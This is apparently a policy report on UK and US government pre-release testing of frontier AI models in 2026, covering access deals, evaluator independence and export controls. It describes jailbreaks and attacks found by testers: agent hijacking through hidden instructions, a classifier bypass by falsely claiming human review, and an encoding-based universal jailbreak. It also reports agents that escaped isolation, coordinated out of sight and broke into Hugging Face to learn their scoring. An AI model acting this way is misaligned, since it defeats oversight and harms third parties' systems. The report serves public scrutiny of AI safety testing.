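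The administration has since added related commitments. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could do all of this without giving any government a model to test. On October 9, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which filled a gap that Axios had found in the framework a month earlier. Officials can learn from these reports what to look for in the next model, but they receive them only after something has gone wrong.

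### From British promises to memoranda

British access began with a public promise in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The "or" left the companies a lot of freedom, because a company could claim to have given priority access by giving officials the model first on launch day, without showing it to them any earlier. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before as well as after release, but the agreement wasn't binding and set no dates.

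Developers and the institute soon disagreed over the details. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. These were fair questions, since the institute was new and had yet to show it could test a model without delaying a launch. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute their next models for testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

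Access in that first year was therefore partial. Hogarth reported in May 2024 that his team had already tested one frontier model before its release, so at least one developer had kept its promise. Clegg's objection is more worrying for Britain because the institute could answer doubts about its competence by doing good work quickly, but it could not change the fact that most of the leading developers are American.

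In 2025 the government replaced some of the promises with written memoranda, signed with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda also covered other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. Including these matters alongside testing gives developers another reason to cooperate, because they would like the government as a customer. It also gives ministers a reason to avoid a dispute about testing that might spoil a deal on something else.

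The institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it presents as a deepening of their partnership. Google DeepMind announced the memorandum in December 2025 and promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Such joint research can last longer than any single test because it gives both teams a reason to talk between launches, but it doesn't guarantee evaluators a set number of days with each new model. The institute's website still advertises "priority access to top models", which repeats part of the phrase Sunak used in 2023.

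Britain's access stopped in September 2026, and these documents could not have prevented it. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without the usual British tests. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

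A senior American official defended the request, saying that these were American companies and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. It is unclear whether the August framework provided for this. Axios reported at the time that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. If the White House had published the text, British officials might have learned in August that they had to wait their turn, and could have tried to negotiate before a launch was at stake.

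On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The interruption had lasted 17 days, counting from the first report of it to the report of its end. The quick recovery suggests that the staff and contacts on both sides were still in place. But the U.S. government, which had signed none of the British memoranda, made the decisions both to suspend access and to restore it.

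### Why companies agree

Developers who let officials test a model give up time and take some risk of exposing their secrets. They do so for several reasons, which depend on different things.

The most straightforward motive is free expertise. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US center had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day. In June 2026, at about the time the White House was restricting the center, OpenAI called for it to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have had little reason to do that. This motive lasts as long as evaluators find things that the company's own testers miss, so a public body that loses staff can also lose access. Private competition could weaken the motive too. The September accord covers audits, and a developer that pays a private firm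 to examine its models may decide that one set of outsiders is enough.

Developers also have a reason to give governments access if they get classified knowledge in return, since it is harder to get elsewhere. A developer may not know which of its model's answers about a pathogen would help a weapons program, because the people who know work for governments. Executive Order 14409 allows the agencies to share their classified assessments with developers where appropriate. No private auditor can share such assessments on its own authority, so this motive should outlast most others. However, it leads companies to cooperate with whichever agency holds the classified information. If the NSA provides it directly, developers have less need of a small center in the Commerce Department. The UK institute has an advantage because it works closely with British intelligence and can offer a second country's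 knowledge.

Reputation is another reason to cooperate, especially for a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The company can tell customers that government experts examined its model, even though they didn't certify it as safe. This helps more when evaluators publish their findings, because customers can then check the claim. The US center has stopped publishing its findings, so a developer whose model did badly can mention the testing as easily as one whose model did well. Reputation is therefore a weaker reason to cooperate with an evaluator that keeps its findings secret. It can also discourage a company from giving access if the company expects a damaging report just before a launch.

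Companies may also cooperate to avoid being forced to by law. If voluntary testing appears to work, legislators have less reason to require it. Developers may therefore lose interest if a law no longer seems possible.

In the US, the threat became much more concrete in 2026. In June, the administration issued Anthropic an export control order that led the company to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS News that this was the first time the government was known to have told a leading AI company to shut off models because it considered them unsafe for the public. Anthropic got access restored only after weeks of negotiation.

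Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed. By July, the administration was also deciding which organizations could be early partners for the most capable models from both companies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cited CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that participation was voluntary.

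After these events, a company would have found it risky to refuse a test. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point about the pressure, but the order creates no license, and a developer could refuse a test without breaking it.

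Access that companies grant out of fear can be extensive, but it depends on who is in office. A president with less interest in AI could remove the pressure without repealing anything. Such access also favors whichever government has the power to cause trouble for companies. British ministers can't use American export controls, so the UK institute has to rely more on the quality of its work, its knowledge of threats and its relationships. When Washington asked developers to exclude Britain, those advantages were not enough to preserve its access.

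### An agreement compared with a legal duty

Companies can leave a voluntary arrangement one at a time. By May 2026, the US center had announced agreements with five developers. If each had a 10% chance of ending its cooperation in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five were still cooperating would be about 59% after one year (0.9⁵) and 21% after three (0.9¹⁵). The 10% is illustrative, but a government that needs every partner can't count on keeping them all, even if each is fairly reliable. Real withdrawals also aren't independent, as when the American request in September affected two of Britain's most important partners at once.

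If a developer refuses access under a memorandum, the evaluation body can complain privately or publicly, but a public complaint may lose it access to the next model. If the law required access, the body could ask a court or regulator for an order or a fine, as the EU can under its AI Act. The developer would then have to weigh a known penalty against the disadvantages of sharing the model. A new minister or chief executive also could not end a legal duty informally.

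The duty would also have drawbacks for evaluators. Legislators would have to define which models it covered, and companies would have reason to argue that theirs fell just outside the definition. Voluntary agreements can rely on a vague understanding that developers know a frontier model when they build one, but no court could fine a company on that basis. Developers might also supply only what the law required and route every question through their lawyers. They might stop telling evaluators informally which safeguard stopped an attack, or stop showing them prototypes that they have no obligation to share.

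The law could avoid much of this loss by setting only a minimum. It could require developers to give evaluators a working copy of each covered model and a version with reduced safeguards a fixed number of days before release. A separate agreement could cover joint research and internal documents. A developer in a dispute with the evaluators could withdraw the extra help but would still have to supply the model. Evaluators could then be more candid about their findings, because the threat of withdrawal would matter less.

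If British law imposed even a minimum duty to provide early access, and the White House asked American companies to refuse it, those companies would have to go against one of the two governments. They might comply with both by launching later in Britain than elsewhere, which would make British customers wait longer. The law would still give the companies a reason to resist the American request, because they could point to a definite loss from complying with it. In September 2026, they could deny the UK institute early access without breaking any British law.

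## Working relationships with developers and the question of independence

An agreement gives evaluators access to a model, but how much they learn from testing it depends partly on how well they know the developer's engineers. These working relationships help evaluators find flaws and get them fixed, but also give them a reason not to upset the companies they test.

### What a relationship adds to an agreement

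Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets past a model's biology filter. If the tester has only a general address for reports, they send a description and wait. If they know the engineer in charge of the filter, they can send the full transcript, learn the same day whether the attack beat the filter or exploited a quirk of the test copy, and try again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's teams met with the UK institute's about once a week from May to August 2025, and that the company built special configurations of its system to follow up on what the testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports daily communication with government testers during critical phases.

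Regular contact also helps developers and evaluators agree on a threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, with what resources and by what route. A developer worried about a lone novice may dismiss an attack that takes an expert a week, while an evaluator worried about a well-funded group will call it serious. Anthropic gave government testers its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests, so they knew what the company counted as a failure. It credits the testers with challenging its assumptions about how much evidence it needed and how quickly it could respond to misuse.

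Evaluators who talk to a developer every week also hear about releases earlier. The UK institute was attacking the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before OpenAI released the products in July and August. The early start gave it time to assign staff and repeat its attacks as the safeguards changed.

### Findings that changed safeguards

The best-documented American case concerns ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. The US center used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time.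 It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center's first verdict was wrong, and a brief test might have ended there, so the case supports OpenAI's view that ongoing work can yield more than one-off tests before release do.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or to further training of its classifiers, the programs that detect prohibited content. The institute looked especially for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a safeguard across many different harmful requests. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding one that defeated the whole system took sophisticated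 techniques and triggered so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the number of reports doesn't show how many attacks criminals would soon have discovered.

Both governments tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. They found that an attacker could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this weakness. The governments also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to avoid detection. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that method. A redesign is better evidence of influence than a patch because it takes more work and affects later models too.

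The governments' accounts agree with the companies' but add little. The AI Security Institute confirms both collaborations in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and says that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes "concrete security improvements" to the center's work in partnership with the UK institute. Both documents refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

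The companies therefore chose which stories to tell. Their accounts are credible in one respect, since a company has little reason to invent failures in its own safeguards, but companies tend to describe the flaws they fixed. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities that developers had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but he didn't say how many they had not addressed. A yearly count of reported, fixed and rejected flaws would be more informative than more success stories, and it needn't reveal how any attack worked.

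Neither company's account mentions delaying or cancelling a launch because of a government finding. A developer usually welcomes findings about flaws it can fix, because fixing them improves the product. It has much less reason to welcome a finding that no available safeguard makes a model safe enough to release. The cases show that the relationships work well for fixable flaws, but they don't show what would happen after a finding that a model isn't safe enough to release.

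### Who owns the relationship?

If former employees of the developers hold most of the contacts, an institute could lose its relationships with developers when those people leave. The UK institute doesn't publish how many of its staff used to work for developers, which would help to show how exposed it is. It says that its 100 or more technical staff bring experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, and its website mentions senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those alumni include Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, and Irving, the departing chief scientist.

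Previous employment may matter less than it seems. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, who leads the red team, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In spring 2026 his team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Davies said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." A tester can evidently earn a developer's attention by finding serious flaws, and a successor could do the same, though it would take time.

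Changes in leadership don't seem to have ended the institute's working relationship with OpenAI. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the start of September 2026, soon after Henry de Zoete replaced Adam Beaumont as director. This is only modest evidence that the relationship depends partly on the institution and not just on individuals, because directors probably have less contact with a developer's engineers than the red team does.

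Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic. That may well have been true of the engineers, but they can't give the institute a model that their executives or the White House has decided to hold back.

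### The case that close ties compromise the evaluator

Evaluators who depend on goodwill have a reason to stay quiet even if they want nothing for themselves. The incentive is easy to write down. Let *B* be the public benefit of publishing an unwelcome finding, *p* the added chance that the developer then ends access, and *V* the value of the access that would be lost. An evaluator who weighs only the public interest will publish when:

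*B* > *p* × *V*

If a developer would otherwise share 12 more models, and publishing a finding adds a 25% chance that it shares none, the expected loss is three evaluations. An evaluator would then keep private any finding worth less than that. The figures are illustrative, but *V* is large for each frontier developer because there are very few of them. This discourages publication even if the developer never threatens anyone. Narayan acknowledged the underlying weakness in October 2026, after British testers regained early access. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

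Some of the government's silence already benefits developers. In January 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. This confidentiality may reassure companies that cooperate, but it also protects any that refuse, because customers and legislators can't tell which companies have refused.

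ABC News reported that critics in the US fear the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. But no public evidence shows that a developer asked the center to stop publishing.

Hopes of a later job could have a similar effect. The New York Times found that many of the UK institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". The phrase implies that they expect to leave, and research on patent examiners gives some reason to worry about how officials treat possible employers.

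Company resources raise a different concern. In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the announced total, and their share is about three times the UK institute's annual funding.

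The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' contribution. None of their share is cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, and a credit usually costs a company less to provide than its list price. If £1 of credits cost 30 pence to provide, £100 million of credits would cost £30 million. The lab also cannot pay salaries with credits, so it will have to hire its scientists with the public money or with the philanthropic gifts that the government also hopes to attract.

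The lab will be an independent nonprofit, not an evaluation body, and its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The gift doesn't give OpenAI or Anthropic any control over the institute's tests, but a lab that builds its tools around their models will find it expensive to change suppliers. If the institute then found that one of those models was giving dangerous help with pathogens, ministers would also have to consider how a public dispute would affect the lab. The announcement promised a scientific advisory committee but included no rules on conflicts of interest. The government still has time to write them, since the announcement also named no director, site or start date.

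Similar offers are becoming common. Earlier that month, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing power (about £190 million at $1.30 to the pound) to AI safety research in Britain, Stan reported. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train frontier models, so it has an interest in their growth even though the institute doesn't usually test Nvidia itself.

OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give the US center more money and support. The company could have selfish reasons, such as avoiding stricter regulation, but lobbying Congress for public money is less worrying than giving the center money directly. Congress sets the amount, OpenAI can't take the money back after a bad result, and the center can spend it on testing OpenAI's products. The center's independence would be at risk if it later came to need OpenAI's help every year to defend its budget.

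### How strong are the replies?

The best reply to doubts about the UK institute's independence is that it has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to developers. The New York Times reported that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Stan mentions that the institute's testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody asked them to take.

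The institute's bluntest public statement came a month after the biosecurity announcement, in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An institute anxious to please developers would probably not have chosen those words. But the criticism applied to the whole industry, which makes it safer to publish than a finding that one company's new model is worse than its rivals'. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions, a decision that had good safety reasons but also protected the developer.

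Conflict-of-interest rules can address financial interests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a decision he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value seemed likely to reach $900 billion. A stake worth £10,000 in early 2023 would be worth up to £2.25 million at the higher valuation, before allowing for dilution by later investors. Selling shares completely removes that temptation, but a rule can't make a researcher end a friendship or give up hope of a future job.

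Publication rules could do more if they left evaluators little choice about what to release. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, offers a model. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, even if no fix is ready. An evaluation body could publish a summary of every evaluation a fixed time after the model's release, leaving out only what would help an attacker. A developer could still refuse to take part, but it couldn't soften a particular report by hinting that it might leave. The rule would be stronger if the British and American governments both adopted it, since a company that disliked it would have fewer lenient evaluators to turn to.

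Outside scrutiny of the institute matters too, but Parliament has had trouble carrying it out. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter sent to de Zoete that September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee, complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away. He wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. De Zoete had only just arrived, so the delay may reflect the change of director more than a wish to avoid questions. But legislators are well placed to ask whether the institute has held back a finding, and they need its officials to attend meetings to do so.

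### What private evaluators can and can't replace

Governments are no longer the only outside evaluators with deep access to AI models. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, as an external evaluator alongside the British and American public bodies. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training.

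Developers have also given METR access after serious incidents. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved during their July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR after reporting that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count American nonprofits among the UK institute's growing competitors.

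Private evaluators face the same pressures over access. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does use free model credits, and it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its GPT-5 report because it contained sensitive information. Moving evaluation outside government wouldn't remove evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. Public status doesn't guarantee better access either, since Anthropic's limit on access to Mythos 5.1 favored American organizations over the British government.

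Secret knowledge remains a government's clearest advantage over a nonprofit. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that helps detect nuclear misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says the company has already deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude and will share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

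Public evaluators can also get a finding to people with the power to act on it. The AI Security Institute advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. For example, Burnham received the institute's November letter on a Sunday and read passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, including a warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also shares its findings with departments that manage risks to power, transport and other essential services. METR can publish an equally good warning, but it can't brief those departments on secret intelligence or expect the prime minister to read its letter to a committee.

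A government could pay for private evaluations that need no secret knowledge, such as measuring how long an agent can work unaided, and check a sample of them itself. Its staff would then have more time for weapons-related testing, though they would still need to do enough general testing to recognize a poor evaluation.

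## How staff and access were used in the events of 2026

Governments had several chances in 2026 to use the evaluators they funded. The UK institute published test results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement, and other British officials used the results. American officials seem to have restricted Anthropic's next models in June with little help from the US center, which later tested the repaired safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR, a private nonprofit, carried out the outside investigation.

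### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and withheld it because of its hacking ability, a minister could reasonably wonder whether the warning was real or just marketing. The UK institute was well placed to answer because, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, it had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier systems. A team put together that week would have had to build the tests and run older models through them before it could make that comparison.

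AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model looks for weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each exercise tests only one skill, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to combine many skills over a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

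The institute counted the steps each model completed, which showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack. If it had recorded only finished attacks, every earlier model would have scored zero.

The simulated company in the institute's range had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Performance was still improving when the model reached the institute's limit on computing, so an attacker with more money might have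 done better.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organizations on computer security, was an obvious user of these results. The institute had recently written guidance with the NCSC on how defenders should prepare for frontier AI, and it directed readers of the Mythos results to the NCSC's advice. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, used the finding in a speech that month. In each case, the results were used to warn or advise. Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model, which ministers had no power to require, so the tests did not bring about the most important decision of the episode.

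Staff and access did help show how long the warning would apply to only one company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges, which the institute took as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. In mid-May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

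The rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 is weak evidence by itself that the newer version had improved. If the two versions were equally good, chance would give the newer one a lead at least that large nearly one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement.

### The same team, eight months later

In April, the institute had predicted that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and said it would build harder ones. On December 1, it reported on the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, whereas each of the institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find.

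| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A perfect score over 12 runs is much harder to attribute to chance than the difference between 3 and 6 out of 10. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error had given them more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the models can do under favorable conditions, and the public would find it harder to get the same help.

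Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute and a security firm, SpecterOps, took five months to design, build and secure the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000. Running the test is cheap for anyone who already has the range, the staff and a copy of the model. A government without them couldn't have got an answer in November, even with a large emergency budget.

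Zero Energy also shows the risk of counting tools as lasting assets. The institute spent five months on a range that two models defeated the first time they tried it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. The range can still rank models by speed and cost, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6, but it can no longer identify a better model by whether it gets through. The lasting asset from April was the team, which knew its old test was becoming less useful and could build another.

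The institute's access to models also lasted, though it was interrupted. The institute tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, a month after the White House reportedly dropped its request that developers keep new models from Britain. The testing gave officials information about the model but didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it within about a week. OpenAI's own rating of the model's cyber capability was "Critical," which the institute's results supported.

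The NCSC responded on the day the institute published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organizations. The NCSC advised technical teams to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC officials had already reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so they understood what a model had to do to get through it. An agency reading an outsider's report for the first time would probably have needed longer to decide how seriously to take it.

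### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

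The decision itself took less than a day. Axios reconstructed it as follows:

1. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards.
2. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.
3. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by the account of a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to do so.
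4. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent the letter imposing the controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs an export license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

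Axios didn't mention the US center in its account of these events, although the center belongs to the department that issued the letter. The strongest evidence that it played some part is the testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handled that, and named the center. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

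His answer does not make clear whether the center examined Amazon's report before Friday evening. Senior officials may have based the decision on the center's advice, relied on its earlier testing, or merely known that such testing existed. Nobody has described a contribution by the center on those two days, so it probably contributed little or nothing.

The center could have determined in the time available whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models wouldn't. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents.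 Anthropic had an obvious interest in its findings, but the center could have checked them. It had working relations with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and running the same requests through a few public models is a small job for a team that tests models.

A good answer might not have changed the decision, because the jailbreak may not have been the main concern. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. If so, officials needed an intelligence agency more than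 an evaluator, because testing safeguards can show how hard it is to misuse a model but not who has been using it.

The center's role in resolving the dispute is clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to the company, the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the center did think that of the old safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with using the jailbreak to justify the controls. But the center hasn't published its assessment, so the public has only Anthropic's description of it.

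The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that the model had "alignment" with American interests. A developer couldn't learn from this what its next model would have to do. Members of Congress had already asked the department, in a June 18 letter (US House of Representatives, 2026), to explain its evaluation methods and how it distinguished between models.

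The episode may leave government evaluators with better access than before. Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to its most capable models and safeguards, along with company engineers to work beside them and computing power for their tests. The promise does not reserve this access for the center. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process. The center may therefore benefit from a threat it had little or no part in making.

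The center could still do useful work that summer. In July, it and the UK institute examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the Commerce Department, dates the model's release to late July, so the two bodies must have examined it within days or started before the release. Khanna welcomed the joint finding but complained that the center no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.

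### The break-in at Hugging Face

During one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

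OpenAI and METR both investigated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation would score them. To reach findings like these, investigators need the company's records of what the agents did and wrote during the incident, because testing a finished model can't provide them.

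Neither the UK institute nor the US center appears to have published an investigation of the break-in, though either may have received a private briefing. Both had relevant expertise and a working relationship with OpenAI, but their agreements cover model testing and joint research, and neither can demand a company's internal records. OpenAI could choose whether to let outside investigators in, whereas an airline cannot refuse a National Transportation Safety Board investigation after an airliner crashes in the United States.

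In August, a US Senate (2026) letter cited the incident and warned that the federal government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge. On August 10, House members asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Their letter (US House of Representatives, 2026) also mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic. Members could question executives in public at a hearing, but they would still need somebody who could read the logs and tell them when an answer was incomplete.

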